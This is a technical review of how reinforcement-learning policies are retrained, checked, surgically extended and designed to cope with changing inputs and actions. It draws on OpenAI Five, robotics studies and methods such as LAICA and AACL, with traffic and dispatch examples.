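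The strongest evidence offered for continuing to train a policy in service comes from two companies. Cursor's code-completion system, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next takes Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab came to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. At Lyft, a self-updating matching algorithm enabled drivers to complete millions more rides a year and increased annual revenue by over $30 million.

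Both results are impressive, but neither shows what frequent scheduled retraining would have achieved. Cursor's system could even count as an example of it, on a very short schedule. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can be a form of continual learning, and object mainly to leaving the timing to people. Both companies also get plentiful feedback, and a poor code suggestion wastes a second or two of a programmer's time. An ambulance service has few calls to learn from, and its mistakes do far more harm.

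The Puffer trial is evidence against assuming that models quickly go out of date. Puffer is a television-streaming website that Stanford researchers used for randomised experiments on real viewers. One of its systems chose video quality with the help of a neural network that predicted transmission times, and the researchers retrained this network every day. *Learning in situ* (Yan et al., 2020) reports no detectable benefit over versions that had gone months without retraining. The network was a predictor inside a conventional planner, not a reinforcement-learning policy, and the comparison measured ordinary drift, so it is weak evidence about sudden breaks. It is still a good reason to measure staleness before adopting a daily retraining schedule.

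Critics of continual learning object that exploration is unsafe. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy also becomes unsafe as conditions change, and they point to research on safe learning. Their reply is fair if the only alternative is a frozen policy, but most operators can also use a fallback. Experiments by Coursey and colleagues suggest that safe learning is not yet dependable just after a change, when a dispatcher would need it most.

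Verification is a harder problem. An engineer can test a frozen policy thoroughly, but Cursor's cycle produces 12 to 16 versions a day, so any lengthy trial would end after the version under test was obsolete. The operator has to rely on automatic tests of each version and on evidence that the updating process as a whole behaves well.

Rewards may also be missing, late or wrong. Behdin and colleagues concede that an agent can't learn without a reward and that a failing sensor can corrupt what it learns, and they limit their argument to cases where the reward is trustworthy. In city traffic, it often isn't. If a signal controller's reward is minus the queue length, and a broken detector on one approach always reads zero, the controller will learn that it can leave that approach on red without reducing its reward.

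For a dispatcher or a traffic signal, the sensible compromise is probably to keep training the policy in the background and release new versions only after they pass checks. Retraining can start on a schedule, when a change detector raises an alarm, or when the city announces a closure.

### Checking a new version

The easiest checks to run are in a simulator. They should test the new policy on the current disruption, normal traffic and any past conditions likely to return, because a policy trained on the closure may no longer make good use of the road once it reopens.

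The next step is shadow running, in which the new policy receives live observations and chooses actions while the existing controller stays in charge. This exposes crashes, slow responses and misread inputs without risk to anyone. Engineers can also examine the cases where the two controllers disagree, but shadow running can't show which was right. If the new policy would have sent a van down route A and the old one sent it down route B, the engineers don't learn how long A would have taken.

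That requires a live trial. Assigning half the vans to each policy would give misleading results, because vans under one policy create traffic for the others. Lyft had a similar problem, since each match changes which drivers are free for the next passenger. Before its global launch, it ran switchback experiments, in which the whole system switches back and forth between two policies. The order should be random so that one policy doesn't get all the rush hours. Analysts should also discard the first part of each period, when the roads still reflect the previous policy's decisions.

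Suppose average trip times in such a trial vary between one-hour periods with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a 1-minute improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Each policy then needs about 2 × 3² × 2.8² = 141 periods, so the trial lasts nearly 12 days, or longer if neighbouring hours resemble each other. That is practical during a six-month closure but too long for a closure of only a few days.

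After release, the operator needs a way to return to the previous version, called rollback. This requires keeping the old weights with the matching software for inputs and actions, and deciding in advance what drop in performance will trigger the switch. If the policy learns in service, the operator also has to pause learning and remove suspect records from the replay buffer, or the next update may bring the fault back. During a road closure, the previous version may send vans down the closed road, so the operator should switch to the fallback controller instead.

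## Carrying a trained network over to new observations and actions

Fine-tuning can start from the old weights only if they still fit the problem's observations and actions. When a city installs a traffic sensor or opens a tunnel, the dispatcher's network needs an extra input or output, and an engineer has to choose starting values for the new weights. Researchers call such edits "surgery". Ideally, the edit leaves the controller's behavior unchanged, and further training then teaches the controller to use the new input or output.

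The best-documented case is OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. The game's publisher regularly changes the rules, and the program's developers kept adding to what it could observe and do. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how they repeatedly edited one network instead of starting over.

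### New inputs and new units

A unit in the first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 2 and −1 and inputs of 3 and 4, it computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Suppose a new sensor adds a third input, which reads 7. Setting the third weight to 0 keeps the result at 2 whatever the sensor reads, while a random weight, say 0.5, changes it to 5.5.

With random weights, every unit in the first layer shifts like this at once, and the later layers receive numbers unlike any they received in training. Berner and colleagues warn that the resulting bad play also causes large training updates, which destroy what the network had learned. So they filled the new column of the weight grid with zeros. The edited network has a longer input but takes the same action as the old one in every game situation.

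Training can still change a weight that starts at zero, because the update is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. Suppose the new sensor reads 7 and the unit's result should have been 3 instead of 2. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.01, one update moves the new weight from 0 to 0.07. The new input needs to be on a similar scale to the others. If the sensor read 700 instead, the same update would set the weight to 7 and add 4,900 to the result.

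The engineer may also want to add hidden units to give the network room for what it learns from the new input. Suppose one layer computes y = W₁x + b₁ and the next computes z = W₂y + b₂. Berner and colleagues gave each new unit in y random incoming weights (extra rows in W₁) and zero outgoing weights (extra columns in W₂). For example, a new unit with incoming weights 0.5 and −0.2 computes 0.7 from inputs 3 and 4. The next layer multiplies that by zero, so z stays the same until training changes the outgoing weight.

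Setting the incoming weights and offset to zero too would preserve the network's behaviour, but the unit would never learn. The update to its outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output, and the update to its incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weight, so both would stay at zero. *Exact Network Surgery* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a new layer's weights and the gate that scales its output both start at zero. Random incoming weights also make the new units differ from each other, whereas identical units would receive identical updates and stay identical.

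This method did not work for the largest part of OpenAI Five, a recurrent layer whose output at each step becomes part of its own input at the next. When the developers doubled the layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, they could not separate incoming from outgoing weights, so they used small random weights instead. They made these as large as they could without noticeably reducing the program's skill.

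Growing a network this way can help even when the problem has not changed. In *Growing with Experience*, Fehring, Lindauer and Eimer (2025) started with small networks and added layers during training without altering what the networks computed. The grown networks scored up to 48% higher on one task and up to 72% higher on another than networks that had been the same size from the start.

Preserving a network's function exactly during expansion may matter less if the network doesn't choose the actions. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) describes adding blocks with random weights to a critic, which estimates values while a separate network acts, and reports no trouble. The method resets the optimiser and lowers the learning rate after each expansion, which probably limits any damage.

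### New actions

Zero weights make a new sensor harmless, but a new action with zero weights can still be chosen. Many policies give each action a score and choose it with a probability proportional to e^score. If routes A and B have scores of 2 and 1, the dispatcher chooses A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27. If a tunnel then opens as a third route and all its output weights are zero, its score is 0 and it immediately gets 9% of the vans. Ten new routes with scores of 0 would together get about half of them.

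A score of −5 avoids this, but then the dispatcher tries the tunnel only about once in 1,500 trips. At 60 trips an hour, that is once every 25 hours, so it would learn slowly whether the tunnel is any good. A higher score speeds up learning but causes more bad trips if the tunnel turns out to be slow.

An engineer can preserve a Q-network's choices more exactly, because the network takes the action with the highest value. Suppose A and B are worth −10 and −15 as before, and the tunnel takes 8 minutes. If the engineer gives the tunnel zero weights and an offset of −60, only exploration will select it. With exploration on 5% of trips, spread evenly over three routes, the tunnel is tried once in 60 trips. At a learning rate of 0.1, it needs 31 tunnel trips to overtake A, which takes 1,860 trips overall. Starting it at −11 cuts this to four tunnel trips, or 240 overall. The new action's value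 should therefore start only slightly below that of the current best action, if the engineer can tell what that value is in each state.

Another option is to copy the weights of a similar action. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, gave language models new actions such as switching to a calculator. Each action's starting weights came from the word that describes it, so a model was initially about as likely to open the calculator as to write "calculate". An engineer could copy route A's weights to the tunnel in the same way. If A and the tunnel both score 2, though, B's share falls from 27% to 16%. Subtracting 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) from both scores keeps B at 27%, and A and the tunnel split A's original 73%. Copying A's weights makes sense only if the tunnel is likely to be useful in the same situations as A.

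Yue and colleagues also forced the models to try the new actions. They inserted one at a plausible point in an attempt, let the model continue, and compared the reward with the original attempt's. Training used these comparisons when all the ordinary attempts at a problem had failed. On an arithmetic puzzle, forced trials raised the success rate by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt.

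Without such trials, an agent can ignore a useful option for a very long time. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents called SpireZero to play the card game Slay the Spire 2 and followed them through the developers' real updates to the game. One update strengthened 12 cards for a character that one agent played. After 300 million further decisions, the agent still almost never took eight of them.

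In another experiment, Wang and colleagues restored a card that an earlier update had weakened. The agent had stopped taking the card, and it refused the restored version all 156 times the game offered it. It needed 400 to 500 million decisions of further training to regain about half of its old preference, over ten times as many as it had taken to abandon the card. The same problem arose with the reopened road, in a much smaller system. When the researchers made an agent take a family of related cards in half of its training games, it began to choose them in its other games too.

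### Handing over an action gradually

In Dota 2, a player whose hero has died can pay to revive it immediately (a buyback). A hand-written script originally made this decision for OpenAI Five. When the developers handed the decision to the network in all training games at once, the network used buybacks worse than the script had. Because the network trained mostly against itself, both teams in those games misused buybacks, and it adapted its whole strategy to that misuse. Its overall skill dropped significantly. Berner and colleagues thought it would probably have recovered, but perhaps only after repeating a large amount of training.

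The developers then began introducing the action gradually. At first the network controlled buybacks in none of the training games, and they slowly raised the share to 100%. The program continued to experience well-played games while it learned the new skill in the others. If its rating fell, the developers went back and raised the share more slowly. They used the same method for other new features whenever possible, although the program coped fairly well when they simply switched to a new version of the game.

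A dispatcher could have the same problem, because its vans create traffic for each other. If it sends too many through the tunnel at first, it may learn to avoid roads that are jammed only because of its own mistakes. The city could open the tunnel on 5% of simulated days at first and raise the share as long as travel times don't get worse.

The developers also set the learning rate to zero for several hours after each surgery so that the optimiser's running averages, which were based on past gradients, could adjust to the edited network. They had to edit the stored old versions of the program too, because the current version played a fifth of its games against them. An operator who keeps old policies for rollback may also have to edit them if the old inputs are no longer available.

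### Removing inputs and actions

Removing an input is awkward because the rest of the network relies on it. In the unit with weights [2, −1], deleting the second input changes the output from 2 to 6. Fixing that input at 4 keeps the output at 2. But if the true value were 8, the original unit would output −2, while the edited one would still output 2. No edit can recover information that the controller no longer receives, so the network has to learn to do without it.

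Berner and colleagues left many obsolete inputs in place and set them to constants. They write that their rule against changing the program's behaviour prevented most edits that remove parameters, though their log records the removal of some obsolete observations. Once an input is constant, an engineer can remove it safely by adding its contribution to the unit's offset. With the second input fixed at 4, the offset would be −4.

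Leaving a constant input in place seems to have weakened OpenAI Five, although by that reasoning it should have done no harm. An abandoned experiment had left 128 learned numbers that no longer depended on the game. While debugging a failed surgery, a team member replaced them with zeros, and the edited program won about 55% of its games against the unedited one. The developers could not explain why zero was special. They suspected that training had missed the improvement because it hardly affected the reward, which included points for intermediate achievements as well as for winning.

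Removing an action is simpler. The engineer blocks it and rescales the probabilities of the others, so without the tunnel, A and B return to 73% and 27%. This doesn't guarantee that the remaining actions are good enough. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that replacing an action can be treated as one removal and one addition.

### OpenAI Five against a fresh start

Berner and colleagues performed over twenty successful surgeries in ten months, about one every two weeks, and many unsuccessful ones. To find out what the surgeries had saved, they trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game with the final network design. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, whereas OpenAI Five had used 770 by its match with the champions. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine performing 10^15 operations per second. These figures cover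 only the updates to the weights, which accounted for about 30% of the cost of a training run.

At two months per run, restarting after each of twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of ten. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison, since they would probably have made fewer changes. Their log groups the changes into 15 dates, and one restart per date would have taken 30 months. Restarting would have been harder still because most of the changes came less than two months apart and would have interrupted the new run before it finished. The team switched to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the championship match, which would have been impossible without the existing network. Always having a skilled agent also let them test features that matter only in expert play.

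Yet Rerun, a fresh agent trained with a fifth as much computation, ended up much stronger. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had levelled off at a lower skill, and was still improving when the developers stopped training it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surgery, because Rerun also benefited from what the developers had learned, including a simpler schedule for settings such as the learning rate. During OpenAI Five's training, the developers had experimented with those settings many times and later reversed some of the changes.

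Wang and colleagues suggest that large learning steps may also have damaged the older network, causing the loss of plasticity described in the previous section. They kept SpireZero's learning steps at about one-twentieth of the usual size. After 3.5 billion decisions, its network adapted to an update as fast as a fresh network that had been trained to copy it. This is good evidence that long training doesn't have to ruin a network, but weaker evidence about surgery, because SpireZero's network accepts new cards without editing.

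Training from scratch on the full problem can also cause difficulties. Rerun had every item available from the beginning, and one of them, Divine Rapier, set off a feedback loop that reduced its skill. OpenAI Five, which encountered the item later in training, did not have this problem.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Open-Ended Embodied Agent via Language-Policy Bidirectional Adaptation*, later used surgery on an agent for Contra, a shooting game still in development. They logged 13 changes in about two months, including new observations, new actions and a new version of the game. They widened the output layer to fit new actions and slowly raised the share of training in each new environment from 0% to 100%. The agent's value estimates changed smoothly after most of the edits, which suggests that the edits did little immediate harm. A test like Rerun would be needed to show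 whether they limited the agent's final skill.

### When to restart

Surgery makes sense when changes arrive faster than a new policy can be trained. Once the inputs and actions stop changing, retraining from scratch is worth trying. For OpenAI Five, it would have added only about a fifth to the computing already used. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the environment is complete and well understood from the start.

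An operator can do both, putting the edited dispatcher into service on the day the tunnel opens while a new one trains in the background. The earlier break-even formula still applies, but L is now the hourly saving of the new policy over the edited one. Surgery would save very little time for the traffic-signal networks that Taschin and colleagues retrained in about two hours, but far more if a fresh run took weeks or had to learn from real traffic.

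Recovery also depends on the size of the change. One update to Slay the Spire 2 lowered a SpireZero agent's win rate by 10 percentage points, almost entirely because of a single card. Further training recovered the loss in three to five hours, using about 3% of the experience needed to train from scratch. Another update, whose effects were spread over 40 cards, cut an agent's win rate from 55% to 21%. After 300 million more decisions, that agent had regained only 10 of the 34 points. Its old weights still gave it a head start, but it was improving no faster than when it first learned to play the character. When an edited policy recovers this slowly, an operator has good reason to start a fresh run alongside it.

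### Replacing the output layer or adding an adapter

If every action changes, the network's old outputs may not be worth keeping. In *From Video Game to Real Robot*, Karttunen, Kanervisto and colleagues (2020) trained agents in the video game Doom to find a red pillar using four actions: forward, backward, left and right. They then replaced these actions with 24 combinations of speed and turning for the Q-learning agents, and with two continuous controls for the agents trained with PPO.

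They tried several ways of reusing the old network. One was to replace the output layer with a random one and train only that layer. Another was to freeze the entire network and train an adapter, an extra layer that converts scores for the old actions into choices among the new ones. They also tried continuing to train the whole network. The table gives success rates near the end of training for three Q-learning agents, and the range of those rates across three PPO agents.

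| Method | Q-learner 1 | Q-learner 2 | Q-learner 3 | PPO agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output layer, rest frozen | 99.9% | 100% | 99.2% | 95–98% |
| Adapter | 66.3% | 100% | 88.9% | 30–32% |
| Train the whole network | 58.9% | 100% | 54.1% | 32–53% |
| Train from scratch | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 56% |

Of these methods, only replacing the output layer worked for every agent. With Q-learning it took 15,000 to 20,000 steps, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 when training from scratch. The adapter probably failed so often because it received only the scores for the four old actions, whereas a new output layer can use everything the previous layer computes. An adapter for the dispatcher would have to decide about the tunnel from the network's scores for A and B, even if the network had detected a queue at the tunnel entrance.

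Karttunen and colleagues then moved one of the Q-learning agents to a real wheeled robot and trained a new output layer there. Two runs of four to five hours each produced success rates of 80% and 100%. In simulation, they also removed some of the four original actions. The agent coped with losing either turn or the backward move, but could not learn the task without the forward move.

Unlike surgery, this method starts by discarding the old behaviour. A random output layer makes random choices, and the Q-learners began by exploring on every step. That was acceptable for a small robot in an empty room, but a city would need to do the early training in a simulator or use a fallback controller. The method also relies on the task staying the same. Karttunen and colleagues note that it was the least effective option in an earlier study that moved networks between different tasks.

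### Attaching a sensor to a trained robot

Recent robotics studies have tested where in a network to add input from a new sensor. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations rather than from rewards, but the problem of adding an input is the same.

Park, Kee and Oh (2025), in *Contact-Aware Modality Augmentation for Fine-Tuning Robot Foundation Policies*, added contact sensing to a large humanoid-robot policy trained without it. One method fed the contact signal into the network's spare inputs, which had previously been filled with zeros. The other used a separate encoder trained from scratch. On one simulated robot, fine-tuning gave a success rate of 48% without contact sensing, 94% with the spare inputs and 74% with the new encoder.

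On a second robot, the new encoder cut success rates on three tasks from 46–51% to 10–15%, while the spare inputs raised them slightly. The encoder sent the rest of the network a type of signal it had never received, much as random weights on a new input would. But the two robots also had different contact signals, so it is unclear why the encoder helped one and harmed the other.

In *Multisensory Continual Learning*, Clark, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a force sensor to a policy trained on camera images from 21 tasks. They fine-tuned it on five new tasks with force readings, and mixed in the old demonstrations to prevent forgetting. The old demonstrations had no force readings, so a learned marker took their place.

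The resulting policy inserted pegs in 13 of 15 attempts. A version without the force sensor succeeded in 9, and a network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded in 6. The new policy also did better than the original on all three groups of old tasks that Clark and colleagues tested, although it had received no additional data on them. Without replay of the old data, the policy's errors in predicting forces on the old tasks rose by almost half, more than after any other change to the method.

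### When all the observations change

Sometimes the controller receives the same information in a different form. If engineers know that a technician swapped two sensor cables, they can restore the network's original behavior exactly by swapping the two corresponding columns of weights. If they don't know what changed, a program may be able to work it out.

*Learning to Undo* (Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang, 2026) proposes LUMOS, a method that learns to convert new observations back into old ones. LUMOS runs the same random sequences of actions in the old and new environments, then trains a network, U, so that the converted observations match the old ones in their average and spread at each step. The old policy acts on U's output with its weights unchanged, and the method needs no rewards from the new environment.

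For example, suppose a new speed sensor reports kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. For the same sequence of actions, the old readings averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 5, and the new ones average 48 with a standard deviation of 8. Either subtracting 18 or dividing by 1.6 would restore the average, but only dividing by 1.6 would also restore the standard deviation.

Mahajan and colleagues tested LUMOS on simulated robots and Atari games. The changes included rotated coordinates, ten times as many sensors, and camera images in place of direct measurements. LUMOS needed fewer samples than training from scratch, often about a tenth as many. It also beat fine-tuning the old policy, which was given a new input layer when the number of inputs had changed. But the method assumes that the new observations contain all the information in the old ones and that the environment otherwise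 works as before, so it could not make up for a failed sensor or handle a road closure that coincided with a change in observations. The random actions would also be hard to justify on real streets.

In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) train a second policy whose only inputs are its recent rewards and actions. In a driving game, it keeps going while the reward stays high and adjusts its steering when the reward drops. A change of cameras doesn't affect this policy, so it can take over immediately. It can also be used to train a replacement, which drives using the new observations and learns to copy what the reward-based policy would have done.

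The reward-based policies achieved 95%, 66% and 70% of normal performance on three tasks. They need frequent, informative rewards, and a dispatcher scored only at the end of each trip doesn't get them. A traffic signal gets rewards more often, but those rewards may change too if it calculates them from the detectors the city is replacing.

Copying an existing policy is also an alternative to surgery. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that surgery cannot convert a network to an arbitrary new design, such as from one without memory to one with it. It proposes using the old policy as a teacher and gradually withdrawing the teacher as the new network learns from its own rewards. The new network can have any inputs, so obsolete ones can be dropped. The city would need to keep the old sensors running, or simulate them, until the teacher was fully withdrawn.

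## Designing policies for action and state spaces that change

With network surgery, an engineer has to edit the network every time the city installs a sensor or opens a route. Policies that have no fixed list of inputs or actions avoid much of this work. They receive a description of each road, sensor or action and apply the same weights to every description, so they can accept a new sensor or route immediately, though they may still use it badly.

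### Blocking unavailable actions

The simplest approach is masking, which keeps a fixed list of actions and blocks the unavailable ones, as in the previous section's example of a withdrawn tunnel. The program sets a blocked action's score to minus infinity before converting the scores to probabilities. Since e^(−∞) is 0, the policy never picks that action. *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* (2026) uses masks to rule out inadmissible choices on each road.

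Masking works well when a road closes and later reopens. If training has not changed the network in the meantime, unblocking route A restores its old score, and the dispatcher avoids the slow relearning of the two-route example. However, someone has to tell the program when the road closes and when it reopens.

The mask must also apply during training, because the Q-learning update uses the highest-valued action in the next state. Suppose a van reaches a junction where road A is worth −10 but is closed, and road B is worth −15. With the mask, the update values the junction at −15, but without it the update uses −10, and the dispatcher keeps steering vans towards a road they cannot use.

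A mask checks each choice separately, so it can miss dangerous combinations. Reversing the lanes on just one of two roads may be fine, but reversing both cuts off a district. The lane-reversal controller therefore has an additional check, which replaces any action that would disconnect the network.

Masking cannot handle an action that nobody planned for. An engineer can reserve spare outputs for future routes, but their weights are untrained, so unblocking one amounts to adding an output with arbitrary weights. The row of zeros that MORPHIN adds to its table for a new action is just as uninformative. Braun (2026), in *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks*, points out a related problem with traffic signals. An output labelled "phase 2" can stand for different movements at different junctions, and padding every junction's list to the same length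 does not give the labels a common meaning.

### Describing actions by their effects

A policy can make a better guess about a new action if each action has an action representation, a vector that describes what the action does. For example, a dispatcher that moves idle ambulances between waiting posts could represent each move by how many kilometres east and north it takes the ambulance. If the dispatcher has learned that a move of (3, 1) is useful in the evening, it can treat a move of (3.2, 0.9) to a newly opened post much the same way.

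Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, turned this idea into an algorithm called LAICA. Its policy has two parts. One part, β, takes in the state and outputs a point e in a space of effects. The other, φ, converts that point into an available action. In their implementation, φ has a row of weights w for each action and chooses action a with probability

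φ(a | e) = exp(w_a · e) / Σ exp(w_a′ · e)

where the sum runs over the available actions. Suppose β outputs (3, 1) and there are two actions, with rows (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). Their scores are 2 and 1, so φ chooses them with probabilities of 73% and 27%. If a third action arrives with the row (0.6, 0.1), its score is 1.9 and the probabilities become 44%, 16% and 40%. The new action gets a large share because its row resembles that of the favourite, and β has not changed at all.

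Surgery also adds a row of weights for a new action. The difference is that LAICA can train the row without any rewards. It uses an additional network, the inverse model, which receives the states before and after an action and guesses a point e. From that point, φ has to work out which action was responsible. Training adjusts both to maximise

E[ log φ(a | e) ] − λ KL

where e is drawn from the inverse model's guess. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between that guess and a standard bell-shaped distribution, and λ sets how much it counts. Actions with nearly identical effects tend to end up close together, since the inverse model can hardly tell them apart.

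When new actions arrive, LAICA keeps its existing weights, including those of β, and adds untrained rows for the new actions. It then takes random actions for a while, records the transitions, and trains φ and the inverse model on them. Finally, it freezes φ and goes back to improving β with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The random actions are impractical outside a simulator. In one test, Chandak and colleagues ran 500 random episodes of up to 150 steps after each change. An ambulance service could not take as many as 75,000 random steps with real ambulances.

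The method also assumes that the reward depends only on the state. This would be a problem for the dispatcher that sends vans to a depot, because every route ends in the same place. Unless the state includes the arrival time, a 10-minute route and a 40-minute route have the same effect, so φ need not distinguish them.

### Why new actions must resemble old ones

Reusing β makes sense only if nearby points in the space have similar effects. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that, for any two actions i and j,

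Σ | P(s′ | s, eᵢ) − P(s′ | s, eⱼ) | ≤ ρ ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and ρ is a constant. The left side is 0 if the actions have identical effects and 2 if they never lead to the same state. With ρ at 0.1 per kilometre, for example, moves that end half a kilometre apart can differ by at most 0.05.

Under this assumption, they prove that the best policy using the available actions falls short of the best policy using every possible action by at most

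γρεR / (1 − γ)²

where R is the size of the largest reward. For the proof to work, ε has to be the greatest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. The paper instead defines ε by the distances between available actions, which is a mistake. Two posts on the same street would make that distance tiny even if the ideal place to wait were across the city.

If φ is imperfect, ρε in the bound becomes ρε + δ, where δ depends on how much the effects of the actions φ recovers differ from the effects of the actions taken.

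This is the bound of Pettet and colleagues from the section on making decisions before a new policy is ready, with ρε in place of η, and it is just as loose. It is more useful for showing what happens over time. As new actions fill in the space, ε shrinks towards zero, so each addition can improve less on the best existing policy. Retraining from scratch after every addition therefore becomes increasingly wasteful.

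Chandak and colleagues do not expect LAICA to work well when a new action is unlike all the earlier ones, such as a tutorial video on a new topic. Suppose the ambulance service buys a helicopter, whose effects don't overlap with those of any existing move. The left side of the assumption is then 2, so with ρ at 0.1 the helicopter has to lie at least 20 units from every other action. Random trials may let φ place it correctly, but β has never output a point in that region, so it has to learn from rewards when doing so helps, much as a new controller would.

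### How LAICA performed

Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA on a maze and two recommendation problems. In the maze, the agent can switch each of the eight actuators around it on or off, which gives 256 combinations. The recommendation problems involve 1,498 video tutorials and 1,843 tools in media-editing software. For these, the researchers simulated users with models built from 29 million and 1.75 billion recorded clicks, respectively.

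Each test split the actions at random into five equal batches. The agent started with one batch and received another at regular intervals. The tests compared LAICA with a policy that restarted from scratch after every change and with one that kept its weights and added outputs for the new actions. The better of LAICA's two versions performed almost twice as well as both alternatives on all three problems. The policy with added outputs preserved its old skill but made poor use of the new actions.

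That lead overstates how much better LAICA handles change. LAICA was already ahead before the first new batch arrived, because describing actions by their effects also speeds up learning with a large, fixed set of actions. And because the batches were random, new actions resembled old ones, whereas real tutorials often arrive in related groups, such as when a company releases a new product.

The maze was especially favourable because opposite actuators cancel out. If all eight push equally hard, the 256 actions have only 81 different effects. A random fifth of the actions covers nearly half of those effects on average, so there is less left to learn from the later batches.

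Chandak and colleagues suggest that LAICA should also be able to handle removed actions, because φ can select the available action whose effect is closest to that of the missing one. They did not test this.

### Scoring actions the policy has never used

LAICA still needs training after each change. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without it. Their policy receives a list of the available actions, each with its representation c, and uses a single network f to score them all:

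π(a | s) = exp f(c_a, s) / Σ exp f(c_a′, s)

No weights belong to any particular action, so the list can change at every step.

The representations come from observing what each action does in a separate test environment. In CREATE, one of the benchmarks, the agent solves physics puzzles by placing tools, chosen from a collection of 2,111, to guide a ball to a goal. To describe a tool, the researchers launched a test ball at it from various directions and at various speeds, and a network compressed the recorded paths into a vector. For a new tunnel, the equivalent might be a few survey drives at different times of day.

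Jain and colleagues trained the policy on a different random subset of the training actions in each episode. When it had all the training actions in every episode, it did better on those actions but worse on unseen ones, because it could rely on the same few actions.

They also tested a policy that outputs a point and takes the nearest available action. This did worse on both familiar and unseen actions, probably because actions with similar descriptions are not always equally useful. For example, two ramps at slightly different angles might send the ball to opposite sides of a wall. LAICA also outputs a point, but it learns how to convert points into actions instead of relying on fixed distances.

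Jain and colleagues trained other policies on one new set of tools to measure how much training their method saves. A policy trained from scratch needed about 3 million steps to match the performance theirs achieved immediately. An ordinary policy that kept its old weights but had a new output layer needed over 1 million. Both would need as much training again for the next set of tools. A dispatcher handling 60 trips an hour would take nearly two years to reach a million.

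The policy improved quickly with further training on the new tools, so its immediate performance was not the best possible. That performance also declined as the tools became less like those in training. In one test, the policy trained with tools such as trampolines and cannons, then had to use fans and conveyor belts. It still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles, but the gap between training and test performance was wider than with more similar tools.

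Later work on language models builds on this approach. Yue and colleagues, who set the starting weights of new actions from related words, cite Jain and colleagues for the principle that a policy should account for which actions are available.

### Keeping old skills as the list grows and shrinks

*Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, from June 2025, extends LAICA's design to handle removed actions and tries to prevent forgetting. Like LAICA, its method, AACL, has a policy that outputs a point and a decoder that turns the point into an action. When actions disappear, AACL masks their outputs, and when new ones arrive, it adds randomly initialised units to the decoder. It then explores at random for 10,000 steps and trains the decoder on the transitions. During this training, elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to important weights to preserve what the decoder has already learned.

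The paper's benchmark uses three games: MiniGrid, in which the agent crosses an empty room, and the video games Bigfish and Atlantis. Each game has three versions with different action sets, ranging from two actions to nine. The agent trains on one version after another, with the set either growing or shrinking. The table gives its average score on all three versions after training. The last column gives an upper limit, the score of an agent that always had access to every action set.

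| Game and change | AACL | Best alternative | All sets available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, growing | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MiniGrid, shrinking | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Bigfish, growing | 18.3 | 17.7 | 24.8 |
| Bigfish, shrinking | 10.0 | 3.0 | 24.8 |
| Atlantis, growing | 59,498 | 51,312 | 296,949 |
| Atlantis, shrinking | 32,818 | 19,541 | 296,949 |

AACL has the highest score in every row, but its lead is small when the action set grows. Shrinking sets are harder for every method, since an agent that finishes with few actions may forget how to use the others. In MiniGrid, fine-tuning scored 0.86 with a growing set but only 0.52 with a shrinking one. AACL also forgot a great deal in Atlantis, where it reached just 11% of the upper limit.

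AACL also performed better immediately after actions were removed. After training with all seven MiniGrid actions, its score on the three-action version had risen by 0.91 without any training on that version, compared with 0.42 for fine-tuning. One likely reason is that ordinary training improves the policy's first choice in each state but does little to improve its ranking of the other actions. When the first choice is removed, AACL's decoder can search for a remaining action with a similar effect.

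The benchmark is a fairly gentle test because it uses actions with similar properties and leaves out games that might become impossible if an action were lost. It also doesn't test a change that adds some actions and removes others, as when a city replaces a bridge with a tunnel.

The formal problem is narrower still, because it requires the best policy to choose each shared action with the same probability before and after a change. Taken literally, this excludes almost any useful new action. If a tunnel faster than route A opens, the best policy goes from always taking route A to never taking it. The paper's example of a cleaning robot that loses its forward movement also breaks this rule, because the robot has to start using other moves instead.

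Like LAICA, AACL depends on random exploration. When the agent explored with its previous policy instead, its score in MiniGrid with a shrinking action set fell from 0.80 to 0.67.

### Generating actions without a list

A more radical design gives the policy no list or description of actions. *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces YamRL, a network that writes actions one byte at a time. A decoder converts the bytes into a number, a list or some other value, which the environment either executes or rejects. If the environment rejects it, the agent receives a small penalty and the environment stays as it was.

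The same design learned to send whole-number commands in one game, pairs of numbers in another, and a precise force for balancing a pole. With its weights frozen, it succeeded in 36 of 60 attempts in the first game, 50 of 60 in the second, and 29 of 60 at balancing the pole. In the second game, the environment accepted only about 1% of attempts during training, which is tolerable only if rejections are quick and harmless.

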